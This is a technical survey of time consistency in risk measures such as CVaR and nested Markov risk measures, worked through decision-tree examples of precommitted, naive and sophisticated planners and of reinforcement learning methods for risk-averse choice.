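# Time consistency of risk measures used to model sequential human choice

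## Risk measures, multi-step decisions and time consistency

A rule for making decisions over several steps is time consistent when an option that ranks higher in every situation that can arise at the next step also ranks higher now, so that the decision-maker still wants to follow the original plan later on. Maximising the average total outcome is time consistent, but many rules that express a dislike of risk are not. A person who follows one of these rules can plan to hold an investment even if the first year is bad, then find after a bad first year that selling now ranks higher under the same rule.

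Economists first encountered the problem of time consistency when studying saving and consumption. It came up again in mathematical finance and operations research after those fields began to quantify risk with formal rules called risk measures. Engineers have since used these measures to describe how people drive or invest, and to infer from people's choices how much risk they will accept.

### Trees and Markov decision processes

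The simplest picture of a multi-step decision is a tree. Someone selling a house starts at the root with an offer and decides whether to accept it or wait. If she waits, next week's offer is random, so the tree has one branch for each possible amount, and she decides again. Each path from the root to a tip is one complete history, and the tip shows the total outcome, which is the sale price less the cost of waiting.

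A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the same problem more compactly. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the date matters, it is included in the state. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, use this set-up with a fixed number of periods and call the record of states, actions and costs over one run a trajectory. The total return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards discounted. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An example is "accept anything above 300,000 in the first month and anything above 280,000 after that." Each policy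 produces a probability distribution over total returns, so choosing between policies means choosing between these distributions.

When two histories lead to the same state with different amounts already earned, the tree keeps them separate but the MDP merges them. Merging them doesn't affect the choices of someone who cares only about the average total, because past earnings add the same amount to every remaining option. But someone who dislikes risk may choose differently when she is 10,000 ahead than when she is 10,000 behind, and then the state must also include the running total.

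### Risk measures, coherence and CVaR

A risk measure turns an uncertain outcome into one number, which the decision-maker uses to rank options. The expectation is a risk measure, and so is the worst possible outcome. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and called the measures with all four coherent. For an uncertain cost Z with risk ρ(Z), where lower is better, they are:

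- Monotonicity: if Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost a adds exactly a to the risk, ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: scaling the cost scales the risk, ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: pooling two costs never creates extra risk, ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Hardly anyone disputes monotonicity and translation invariance. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity have critics, as Coache and Jaimungal note, because risk may grow faster than the size of a position. Convex risk measures, a wider class, replace both with a weaker condition, convexity. Positive homogeneity is a strong claim about people. It implies that someone who turns down a ten-dollar gamble for a sure amount would also turn it down if both the gamble and the sure amount were a thousand times larger.

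Every coherent risk measure ρ can also be written as a worst-case expectation, ρ(Z) = max over q in Q of E_q[Z], where Z is the cost and Q is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. The measure is the plain expectation when Q contains only the true distribution, and the worst-case cost when Q contains every distribution. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, interpret the envelope as a person's doubt about the stated probabilities.

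The most important coherent measure for what follows is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called average value-at-risk or expected shortfall. CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the mean at α = 1, and a smaller α means more risk aversion. The worst outcomes are the highest costs or the lowest rewards, and α has the same meaning in both cases. Some authors, including Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018) in *Risk averse stochastic programming* and Uğurlu (2018) in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, instead use α for the fraction left out of the average, so their level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

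Take a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.1, 40 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.6. Its mean is 72. At α = 0.2 the worst fifth of the probability takes in all of the 0.1 at zero and another 0.1 from the 0.3 at forty, so

CVaR = (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.2 = 20.

The same sum gives 44 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 0.1. The block of probability at 40 has to be split for this to come out right. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the cut-off; it is exact for continuous distributions, but for this lottery it would give 30. The general formula avoids the trouble. Uğurlu states it for costs, and for rewards it becomes

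CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − Z, 0)] / α }.

Here the best s is 40, and 40 − (0.1 × 40)/0.2 is again 20.

The risk envelope of CVaR at level α contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.2 the limit is five, and the worst distribution in the envelope puts probability 0.5 on 0, 0.5 on 40 and none on 100. The CVaR is therefore 20, and it would still be 20 if the top prize rose from 100 to 1,000.

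### Two meanings of time consistency

*Consistency of evaluations* is a requirement on the rule that scores the options. If option X scores at least as well as option Y in every state that can arise at the next step, X must also score at least as well as Y now.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) gives a small example in which time consistency fails. A quantity moves up or down twice. The risky option costs 100 if the two moves differ and nothing if they agree, while the safe option always costs 50. The decision-maker believes that the chance of an upward move is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same at both steps, and scores each option by the higher of its two expected costs. After either first move, the chance that the second move differs could be as high as 0.6, so the risky option scores 60 and the decision-maker prefers the safe one. Before the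 first move, however, the chance that the two moves will differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under both beliefs, so the risky option scores 48 and the decision-maker prefers it.

*Consistency of choices* concerns the plan. Pichler and colleagues call an optimal policy time consistent if, at every later stage, the rest of the policy is optimal for the problem that remains. This is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality from dynamic programming. They point out that the principle is vague until "optimal" is defined for the later stage. The usual reading is that the person applies the same measure again, at the same α, to whatever can still happen. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) describes earlier work with a different reading, which breaks CVaR down consistently over time by letting the risk level change with events. The common statement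 that CVaR is time inconsistent therefore refers to CVaR with a fixed α, applied afresh at each step.

Choices can be consistent even when evaluations are not, because consistency of choices concerns only the best plan in one particular problem, while consistency of evaluations must hold for every pair of options one could construct. For example, if one action has a higher payoff than the alternatives on every branch of the tree, even an inconsistent rule will keep selecting it. Keeping to a plan therefore does not show that a person evaluates risk consistently.

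Conversely, Pichler and colleagues prove that consistent evaluations guarantee a consistent plan when only one plan is optimal. The guarantee can fail when several plans are optimal, as Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018) show in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* with a rule that minimises the worst possible cost. In a shopping version of their example, a fair coin decides whether a good costs 1 or 4 per unit, and the person must then buy between one and two units. Buying one unit at either price has a worst-case cost of 4. Buying two units at the low price and one at the high price also has a worst-case cost of 4, so both plans are optimal at the outset. But if the price turns out to be low, the second plan costs 2 when buying one unit would cost only 1. Buying any amount between one and two units at the low price gives the same worst case, so the tie is not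 a coincidence of the numbers.

Strict monotonicity rules out such plans. It requires that making an outcome worse, with any positive probability, makes the score worse. CVaR with α below 1 does not satisfy it, as the 1,000 prize above shows. The shopping example therefore also applies to CVaR applied step by step with α below one half, because with two equally likely branches that CVaR equals the value of the worse branch.

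### Why expected utility passes

If the chance of an upward move in the two-move example is known to be 0.4, the risky option has an expected cost of 60 after an upward move and 40 after a downward one, so its value today is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. Today's value is a weighted average of tomorrow's values, with the same positive weights for every option, so an option that is better in both states tomorrow cannot be worse today.

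Expected utility inherits this. Replace each total outcome X by its utility u(X), and the expectation still splits across tomorrow's states s:

E[u(X)] = Σ P(s) · E[u(X) | s].

The function u can be as curved as one likes, so a person can be very averse to risk and still perfectly consistent. For the argument to hold, she must keep the same u throughout, apply it to the total including what she has already received, and update her probabilities by Bayes' rule. In an MDP, applying u to the total means adding accumulated wealth to the state, as Haskell and colleagues note. Pichler and colleagues cite a near-converse, a 1978 result by Weller that, under certain assumptions, consistent planning is equivalent to maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating.

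The worst-case rule failed in the same tree because its weights changed. It used a chance of 0.4 after an upward move and 0.6 after a downward move, and no single belief held today could match both. CVaR fails for a similar reason. At the start, the worst share α of all outcomes may lie entirely in the bad branch, so the good branch gets no weight. If the person then reaches the good branch, the rule selects a new worst share there, among outcomes that had no weight in the original plan.

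Among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the expectation and the worst case keep their value when applied repeatedly over time. Pichler and colleagues report this result from Kupper and Schachermayer, and Uğurlu adds the condition that no single scenario has positive probability. Dropping the coherence requirement adds few options, because Kupper and Schachermayer's consistent measures form a one-parameter family corresponding to expected utility with an exponential utility function. Composing one-step measures from the last step backwards (nested evaluation) also guarantees consistency. But nested CVaR is a different measure from the CVaR of the total, so it gives different values and sometimes leads to different choices.

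### Three ways to live with a change of mind

The standard account of what an inconsistent person does comes from Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He left risk out on purpose and studied someone who spreads consumption over time and discounts the future. Such a person confirms her earlier plan on every later date only if she discounts at a constant rate; otherwise she keeps wanting to revise it. His distinctions carry over to risk with little change:

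- A precommitted planner (some authors say resolute) chooses the best plan as seen from the start and carries it out.
- A naive planner chooses the best plan as seen from now at every step, without foreseeing that later selves will choose anew.
- A sophisticated planner foresees what later selves will choose, cannot bind them, and takes the best action now given their choices.

With a consistent rule and no ties, all three behave alike.

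Researchers disagree about whether inconsistency is a fault. Iancu and colleagues report that the axiomatic literature on risk treats it as a sign of irrational behaviour. Strotz found "nothing patently irrational" in a person who disagrees with her later self, provided she takes the conflict into account. The dispute matters less for a model of human choice than for a bank's risk policy, because if people do change their minds, a model that rules this out is wrong about them, however attractive its axioms.

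### What an inverse method does

A behavioural model predicts what a person will do from what she values and how she treats risk. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed choices and searches for the preferences under which the model would have produced them or made them most likely. According to Singh and colleagues, most IRL methods assume that people minimise expected cost, and a robot that relies on this assumption around people who dislike risk could misjudge them badly when safety is at stake.

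A one-step example shows how the error leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose the top prize in the lottery above is a concert ticket worth 100 to the person, and she is indifferent between the lottery and 50 in cash. CVaR with α = 0.56 describes her preferences exactly. An observer who assumes that she maximises expected value estimates the ticket's value to her by solving 0.3 × 40 + 0.6v = 50, which gives about 63. That model fits the observed choice perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the error from the data. If she is then offered the ticket or 80 in cash, the observer predicts that she will take the cash, but she takes the ticket.

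When a decision has several steps, the observer must also make assumptions about whether the person applies her risk measure once to the total or step by step, and whether she foresees her own later choices. A mistake about either can distort the inferred α, much as the mistake about risk distorted the price of the ticket.

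## CVaR of the total outcome and three ways to act on it

Someone who judges plans by the CVaR of their total outcome can rank every plan at the start. But the ranking doesn't determine what she will do halfway through, when some of the outcomes it was based on can no longer happen. Gagne and Dayan, who study how people and animals plan under risk, illustrated this problem in 2021 with a two-stage tree small enough to check by hand.

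### A preference that reverses on arrival

The person starts at A. If she goes left, she loses 4 for certain. If she goes right, she gains 2 with probability 0.9, and the problem ends. With probability 0.1, she moves to B, where she chooses again. If she goes right at B, she gains nothing. If she goes left, she gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

Going left at A is worse than anything that can happen on the right, so she goes right whatever her α. Left would be worth considering only if going right could lead to something worse than −4, like the remote loss of 5 in an extended version of the tree. That leaves two plans to compare. If she plans to go left at B, her total is 2 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.09 and −2 with probability 0.01. If she plans to go right at B, it is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

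Take α = 0.1. The worst tenth of the second plan consists entirely of zeros, so it scores 0. The first plan scores

(0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7,

and she plans to go left. Now suppose she arrives at B and applies CVaR with the same α to what can still happen. The loss of 2 has a probability of 0.1 at this point and fills the worst tenth on its own, so left scores −2 and right scores 0. She no longer wants to go left, although α is the same and the gamble is exactly the one she planned for.

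The reversal doesn't depend on the choice of α = 0.1. Seen from A, for α between 0.01 and 0.1, the plan to go left at B scores

(−0.02 + (α − 0.01)) / α = 1 − 0.03/α,

which beats the zero from going right when α exceeds 0.03. For α above 0.1 the tails of both plans take in equal amounts of the prize of 2, and left stays ahead by 0.07/α. On arrival at B, left scores −2 for any α up to 0.1, and above that

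(−0.2 + (α − 0.1)) / α = 1 − 0.3/α,

which is positive only when α exceeds 0.3. Anyone with an α between 0.03 and 0.3 therefore plans to go left and, on arrival, prefers to go right. A more cautious person prefers right both times, and a less cautious one prefers left both times.

This happens because B makes up the entire worst tenth of the distribution seen from A. Every outcome at B is worse than the prize of 2, and B has a probability of 0.1, which equals α. CVaR takes a plain average inside the tail, so when she plans at A, she compares the two actions at B by their means, 0.7 and 0, as a risk-neutral person would. Her risk aversion affects only the weight she gives to B as a whole.

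With a smaller α, the tail covers only part of B. At α = 0.05 it covers the worse half, so a person planning ahead evaluates the choice at B by CVaR at level 0.5. For any α up to 0.1, the level used at B in the plan is α/0.1. The two thresholds therefore differ by a factor of ten, with 0.03 equal to 0.3 times the probability of reaching B. If that probability were 0.01, the reversal would occur for α between 0.003 and 0.3. The rarer the setback, the wider the range of α for which people plan to take a risk after it and then refuse. An investor who plans to hold her shares through a bad year but sells when it comes may be in this position.

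### The precommitted planner and her target

In this tree, a precommitted planner can simply list the plans, score each one from A, and carry out the best, which at α = 0.1 means going left if she reaches B. Longer problems have too many plans to list, because a plan may prescribe a different action after every possible history. The general formula for CVaR, which maximises over a cut-off s, makes the list unnecessary. The cut-off acts as a target for the total, and the formula subtracts from it the expected shortfall below it, divided by α. The planner can maximise over plans and s in either order, so she can fix a target, find the plan with the smallest expected shortfall, and then try other targets. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott turned this into a dynamic program by adding the remaining target, which is s minus what the planner has received so far, to the ordinary state. Uğurlu sets out the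 same procedure for costs, where s is a budget, and gives the proof that the planner needs to know nothing else about the past. With discounting, she must also divide the remaining target by the discount factor at each step, since later rewards count for less.

On the tree, the procedure runs as follows.

1. At B, with a remaining target s between 0 and 1, going right leaves a shortfall of s. Going left leaves a shortfall only if she loses 2, so the expected shortfall is 0.1 × (s + 2). Left is better when s exceeds 2/9. For targets above 1 left is always better, and for targets of 0 or less right is at least as good.
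2. At A, the prize of 2 covers any target up to 2. The expected shortfall of going right is therefore the shortfall at B multiplied by 0.1.
3. She then compares targets by s minus the expected shortfall divided by α. At α = 0.1 this rises to 0.7 at s = 1, stays there until s = 2 and then falls. With a target of 1 she goes left at B, and her score is 0.7, as before.

At α = 0.02 the best target is 0, and she plans to go right. The rule for B is the same in both cases, and only the starting target depends on α.

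Her past earnings matter because they affect the remaining target. Suppose going right at A pays 2 with probability 0.8, leads to B with nothing earned with probability 0.1, and leads to B with 1 already earned with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the best plan goes left at B if she has nothing and right if she has 1. It scores 0.7, whereas gambling in both cases scores 0.5 and playing safe in both scores 0. A policy that depends only on the ordinary state must take the same action at B in both cases, so it cannot follow this plan. Many learning methods for CVaR search only among such policies. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that this restriction can exclude the best plan.

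The target also explains how this planner can be consistent when CVaR is not. For a fixed target s, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the expected value of a utility function that rises linearly up to s and is flat beyond it. Expected utility is time consistent, so someone who keeps her original target never wants to leave the plan. Someone who applies CVaR afresh at B in effect chooses a new target there. At α = 0.1 the best new target is 0, down from at least 1, and going right is certain to meet it.

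Uğurlu observes that once past costs have used up the budget, the remaining problem is risk-neutral. The same happens with rewards when the target is too high for any remaining prize to exceed. Every unit she gains then reduces the shortfall by one unit, so she wants the highest average. She is in this situation at B when the target is between 1 and 2, and it gives the same near-indifference to risk that came from B's place in the tail.

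In principle, she must solve the inner problem for every s to find the best target. Uğurlu avoids this in problems without a final date by fixing s in advance at the cut-off that some reference policy would produce. He calls the choice heuristic, and on the tree it can miss the best plan. With α = 0.09 and the reference policy "right at B", the cut-off is 0, so the planner goes right at B and scores 0. The best plan goes left and scores 0.67. If she had started from the reference policy "left at B", the cut-off would have been 1 and she would have found the best plan.

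Muni and colleagues describe further difficulties with learning from experience. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the planner receives no feedback until the end, when she compares her total with the target. The calculation also relies on value functions of a special, unbounded form. If an algorithm starts from ordinary bounded values and repeats the update, the values converge to zero everywhere, so the planner can't use them to choose between actions.

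Muni and colleagues repair both faults by crediting each step with how much it reduces the shortfall. With a target of 1, the prize of 2 at A gets a credit of only 1, because the second unit lies above the target. At B, the credit is 1 for a gain of 1 and −2 for a loss of 2. The expected credit for the precommitted plan is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, so the expected shortfall is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, and the score is again 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. Their method still has to approximate the target on a grid, but they bound the resulting error in terms of the grid spacing.

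### Carrying a risk level instead of a target

A second method replaces the target with a risk level that changes along the way. It rests on a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, published in 2016, which splits the CVaR of a given plan across the states s′ that can come next:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(Z | s′).

The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and have an average of 1 under the true probabilities. They shift probability towards bad states, as in the risk envelope, and set the new risk level in each state. On the tree with α = 0.1, the minimizing weights are 10 on B and 0 on the prize of 2. The risk level at B is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, where CVaR is the plain expectation, so the planner goes left. We can therefore describe the same precommitted person either as holding on to a target or as becoming risk-neutral in the bad branch.

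In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed using this decomposition to find the best plan as well as to score a given one. Their recursion works backwards, choosing the best action separately for every state and level. It had two apparent advantages over the target method. The level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can be any size, and a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every starting α. Many researchers built on the recursion, and the claim that it finds the optimum went largely unchallenged for several years.

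Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the claim is false, however finely one divides the levels. In their counterexample a fair coin puts the planner in one of two states. In one she receives 10. In the other she chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. Her α is 0.5. If she takes the certain 0, the worst half of her outcomes is all zeros and the plan scores 0. If she gambles, the score is

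(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best possible score is therefore 0, but the recursion reports 4.

The score of 4 can be explained as the result of a game against an opponent who chooses the weights to make the score as low as possible. In the real problem, the planner commits to an action first. If she chooses the certain 0, the opponent moves all the probability to the choice state and she scores 0. The recursion reverses the order and lets her pick a different action for each level the opponent might assign. If the opponent put all the probability on the choice state, the level there would be 1, and she would switch to the gamble, whose mean is 40. The opponent does better by putting a probability of only 0.6 there. The level is then also 0.6, both actions are worth 0, and the score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. No actual plan achieves this score, because the planner would have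 to be ready both to gamble and to refuse in the same state. The recursion is also a poor guide to action here, because at a level of 0.6 it assigns the same value to two actions whose true scores are 0 and −14.

Pflug and Pichler's original result still holds, since it concerns a plan whose actions don't depend on the weights. Hau and colleagues suggest that the error went unnoticed because the recursion evaluates such plans correctly and fails only when it is used to choose actions. They trace the mistaken claim through several later papers and note that it affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The target method doesn't have this problem, because both of its steps are maximisations and can be swapped.

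Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the source of the error in how the recursion scores its own policies. They prove that its score is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes a policy look better than it is. In a three-action example, again from Hau and colleagues, the recursion starts at α = 0.5 and selects the second action, although the third is best for any starting α from 0.375 up to 0.6875. Scoring that policy correctly would require a level of 1 in the choice state, but the policy selects the second action only at levels of 0.5 or below, so no level meets both requirements.

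They also use the example to rule out the other claimed advantage, because in it no single policy that depends only on the state and the current level can be optimal for every starting α. Godbout and Durand say the target method is also limited to one starting α, but Muni and colleagues obtain the policies for every starting α in one run. The formula supports Muni and colleagues, because the search for the smallest shortfall does not use α. The planner uses α only to pick her starting target, as with the 2/9 rule at B.

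If a modeller of human choice computes a "precommitted CVaR" policy with Chow and colleagues' recursion, the result may therefore not be the true precommitted CVaR policy. Gagne and Dayan used an adapted version of that recursion for the precommitted agent in their gridworld simulations. Their small tree example avoids this problem because one can list its plans and score them directly.

### Planners who choose again

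A naive planner also begins by solving the precommitted problem. She takes the first action of the best plan, discards the rest of the solution, and solves a new problem at the next state with her original α. At A with α = 0.1 she finds the plan worth 0.7 and goes right, expecting to go left at B. At B she finds that right scores 0 and left −2, and she goes right. (Economists have used the same kind of planner to explain why gamblers stay in a casino longer than they intended, with prospect theory in place of CVaR.)

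The sophisticated planner works backward. She first predicts what she will want at B, which at α = 0.1 is to go right. She then takes that choice as fixed and evaluates each action at A. Going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0, which is still better than losing 4. She must pass the full distribution of outcomes at B back to A, rather than the single number used in nested evaluation, because the CVaR of the total depends on the whole distribution.

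| Planner, α = 0.1 | Expects to do at B | Does at B | Score she expects at A | Score of what she does, seen from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | left | left | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Naive | left | right | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | right | right | 0 | 0 |

The naive and sophisticated planners make identical choices in this tree. They differ only in what they expect, which an observer cannot see from their actions. Their choices differ if the certain loss of 4 at A becomes a certain gain of 0.5. The precommitted planner still goes right, since 0.7 is better than 0.5, and later goes left at B. The naive planner goes right for the same reason but changes her mind at B, and her actual behaviour scores 0 as seen from A. The sophisticated planner foresees this and takes the 0.5, giving up a 90 per cent chance of 2 because of what she would do in the remaining 10 per cent of cases.

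She would also pay for a device that forced her to go left at B. Paying a fixed amount in every outcome lowers the CVaR by exactly that amount, so she would pay anything less than 0.2 in the changed tree and anything less than 0.7 in the original tree. A naive planner would pay nothing for the device, because she already expects to go left.

Past earnings don't affect what the naive and sophisticated planners choose. By translation invariance, money already in hand adds the same amount to the CVaR of every remaining option, so it cannot change their ranking. In the version of the tree where a planner can reach B with or without 1 in hand, both of these planners go right in either case when α = 0.1. The precommitted planner gambles only when she arrives with nothing. An observer who didn't know about her target might conclude that her taste for risk depends on her past earnings.

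### Which planner "fixed CVaR" describes

Gagne and Dayan's fixed CVaR model applies CVaR at the same preferred level in every state. They describe it as an agent that can make a plan and then defect from it. That description fits a naive planner, but the dynamic program in their Appendix B computes the choices of a sophisticated one.

The program works backwards from the final period. For each state and action, it calculates the CVaR of the future total at 21 levels, which together approximate the whole distribution. It then finds the action with the highest CVaR at the preferred level and passes that action's values at all 21 levels to the previous period. The earlier step therefore accounts for what the agent will actually do later. A program for the naive planner would have to pass back the values of the best precommitted continuation, then replace that continuation with a new one when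 the agent moved on.

At a preferred level of 0.1, the fixed CVaR program scores going right at A as 0. It never contains a plan to go left at B, so the agent has no such plan to defect from. One sees a defection only by comparing the agent's behaviour with the precommitted plan. In the original tree, the program and the agent in the verbal description act the same way. In the version with a certain gain of 0.5, the program takes the gain, while the agent in the verbal description would go right.

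The fixed CVaR program uses the same decomposition as Chow and colleagues' recursion, but the flaw that Hau and colleagues found doesn't affect it. Once the program has chosen an action at the preferred level, it keeps that action at all the other levels, so the decomposition only has to evaluate a given plan. The remaining error comes from interpolating between the 21 levels.

### Agents that act greedily on CVaR

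In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the whole distribution of future returns after each action, whereas ordinary methods learn only the mean. An easy way to make such an agent risk-averse is to have it choose, in each state, the action whose learned distribution has the highest CVaR. Dabney and colleagues introduced this kind of action selection in 2018, and *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that they did not examine the theoretical properties of the policies it produces.

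Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, found that the standard version can settle on a policy that is optimal neither for the CVaR of the total nor for CVaR applied step by step. What it optimises depends on which later actions the learned distributions assume. Suppose the agent updates each distribution assuming it will also choose by CVaR in the next state. In a problem with a fixed end, exact updates of this kind reproduce the fixed CVaR program, and the agent is a sophisticated planner. Each choice is the best available given the later ones, but together they need not maximise any single score from the start. On the tree with a guaranteed gain of 0.5, this agent takes the 0.5 and misses the plan worth 0.7.

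An agent that learns its distributions while following a risk-neutral policy, and applies CVaR only when it acts, can get a different result. It evaluates going right at A as if it will then go left at B, because left has the higher mean. This matches the naive planner's forecast at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.02, where the naive planner expects to go right at B and scores the plan at 0, while this agent still assumes left and scores going right at A at −0.5. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this kind of error to computing the CVaR of the current action without accounting for how risk aversion will change the next one. In its experiments, a simple agent of this kind learned a noisy policy that made little apparent sense, and it did worse than a method that adjusted its policy directly to raise the CVaR of the total. A corrected distributional agent matched that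 method but did not beat it.

Lim and Malik proposed a new update rule to bring the learned policy closer to the best one for the total. According to *Beyond CVaR*, their method addresses the special case where some policy that depends only on the ordinary state is optimal. Outside that case, the agent needs to know how much it has received, and recent methods return to Bäuerle and Ott's enlarged state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running quantity called the stock, which serves the same purpose as the remaining target, and searches a grid of starting values for it. The resulting policy comes within a stated margin of the best achievable CVaR. An agent that follows it is a precommitted planner, so at B, with a target of 1 still to meet, it goes left.

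## Nested Markov risk measures

Someone who scores plans by the CVaR of their total outcome must either keep track of a target from step to step or accept that she may change her mind. Nested evaluation avoids both. She applies a one-step risk measure at the last step, treats the result as a sure amount, and repeats this at each earlier step until she reaches the first.

### The formula, from the inside out

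Suppose the costs Z_0, Z_1, …, Z_T fall due at successive steps. Their nested value, seen from the start, is

ρ_{0,T} = Z_0 + ρ_0( Z_1 + ρ_1( Z_2 + … + ρ_{T−1}(Z_T) … ) ).

The calculation begins in the innermost bracket. One step before the end, the person knows her current state but not the last cost, and ρ_{T−1} turns the distribution of that cost into one number, which can differ from state to state. She then adds Z_{T−1}, the cost of the step before. One step earlier, this sum is uncertain because she doesn't yet know which state she will reach, so ρ_{T−2} turns it into one number. She continues until only Z_0 is left to add, which she already knows. Rewards work the same way, except that the lowest outcomes are the worst.

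Take a house seller who has an offer in hand and can wait at most two more weeks. Each week brings an offer of 280,000 or 320,000 with equal probability, each week of waiting costs 5,000, and she must accept the last offer. Her one-step measure is CVaR at α = 0.8. In thousands, the two steps are:

1. Next week, the final offer will still be uncertain. Its CVaR is (0.5 × 280 + 0.3 × 320) / 0.8 = 295, so waiting will be worth 290 after the 5 for the extra week.
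2. Next week's offer will be either 320, which she will take, or 280, which she will refuse because waiting is worth 290. The CVaR of these two values is (0.5 × 290 + 0.3 × 320) / 0.8 = 301.25, so waiting is worth 296.25 today.

She therefore sells today for anything above 296,250 and next week for anything above 290,000. If she plans to wait and refuse an offer of 280,000, she receives 315,000 with probability 0.5, 310,000 with probability 0.25 and 270,000 with probability 0.25. The CVaR of this total at 0.8 is about 299,400. If today's offer is 298,000, the nested planner sells and the precommitted planner waits.

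### Why consistent evaluation takes this form

Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that a time-consistent way of evaluating a stream of costs must have this nested form if it meets two conditions. Coache and Jaimungal set them out: a cost due now adds its own amount to the risk, and a stream of zeros has no risk.

Suppose we replace all of a person's costs from tomorrow on with a single charge, due tomorrow, equal to tomorrow's evaluation of them. Tomorrow she will be indifferent between the original costs and the charge, whichever state she is in. Consistency then requires her to be indifferent today as well. Today's evaluation can therefore depend on the later costs only through tomorrow's evaluation of them, and repeating the replacement at each step produces the nested formula. Conversely, nesting one-step measures that satisfy monotonicity always gives consistent evaluations.

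The theorem allows one-step measures other than CVaR, and the measure can change from step to step. A consistent person could use a stricter α after a loss than after a gain, as long as her evaluation today takes this into account. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, note that a consistent measure can depend on the whole past, but that this makes the planning problems too hard to solve. Like Ruszczyński, they therefore add a Markov condition, under which the one-step measure may depend only on the current state, the probabilities of the next states given the action, and the values of those next states. A person who becomes more cautious after a loss can satisfy this condition only if the state includes the loss.

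### The risk-averse Bellman equation

Fix a policy for the moment. The nested formula says that its value in state x at step t is the one-step risk of the next cost plus the policy's value in the next state x′. To find the best policy, one replaces the fixed action with a minimum over actions a:

V_t(x) = min over a of ρ_t( c(x, a, x′) + V_{t+1}(x′) ).

Here c is the cost of the move, and ρ_t uses the probabilities of x′ given x and a. After the last step, V is zero. If ρ_t is the expectation, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

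Monotonicity lets the planner choose actions one at a time. Lowering the value of any next state never raises the value of the current one, so whatever she does now, she loses nothing by following the best continuation from every state she might reach. She can work out those continuations first and then choose only the current action. With the CVaR of the total, following the best continuation from each state can leave her worse off, as the choice at B showed.

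The equation also shows why she never abandons the plan. When she arrives at x′, she faces the minimisation that she already solved in computing V_{t+1}(x′), with the same numbers in it. The house seller who gets 280 next week compares it with 290, just as she expected to. The precommitted, naive and sophisticated planners therefore all behave alike, and none of them would pay for a device that binds her later self. (Ties are an exception. Other plans can have the same score at the start and do worse later, as in the shopping example, but the Bellman equation finds a plan that is best in every state.)

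Like the naive and sophisticated planners, a planner who uses a nested Markov risk measure doesn't need to remember what she has earned or spent. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* that in a discounted problem with no final date, at least one optimal policy under the nested measure depends only on the current state.

### A game against an adversary

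Every coherent one-step measure is a worst-case expectation over a risk envelope, so one can read the nested formula as a game. The planner chooses an action, and an imaginary adversary then replaces the true transition probabilities with the worst ones in the envelope. The next state is drawn from these distorted probabilities, and the game continues from there. For CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of any next state by at most 1/α.

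In the house sale, α = 0.8 lets the adversary raise the chance of a low offer from 0.5 to 0.625, so the final offer is worth 0.625 × 280 + 0.375 × 320 = 295, as before. Under the nested measure, the adversary can do this in both weeks, which raises the chance of two low offers in a row from 0.25 to about 0.39. If the planner instead applies CVaR once to the total, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole history by at most 1/α, so the same chance can rise only to 0.3125. A nested measure applies this limit separately at each step, so over T steps the probability of a history can grow by a factor of up to 1/α^T.

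Tamar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that planning with a nested coherent measure is essentially the same as planning in a robust MDP, where the planner doesn't know the exact transition probabilities and prepares for the worst ones in a given set. A person who planned this way would distrust the odds again each time she acted, however well the earlier steps had turned out.

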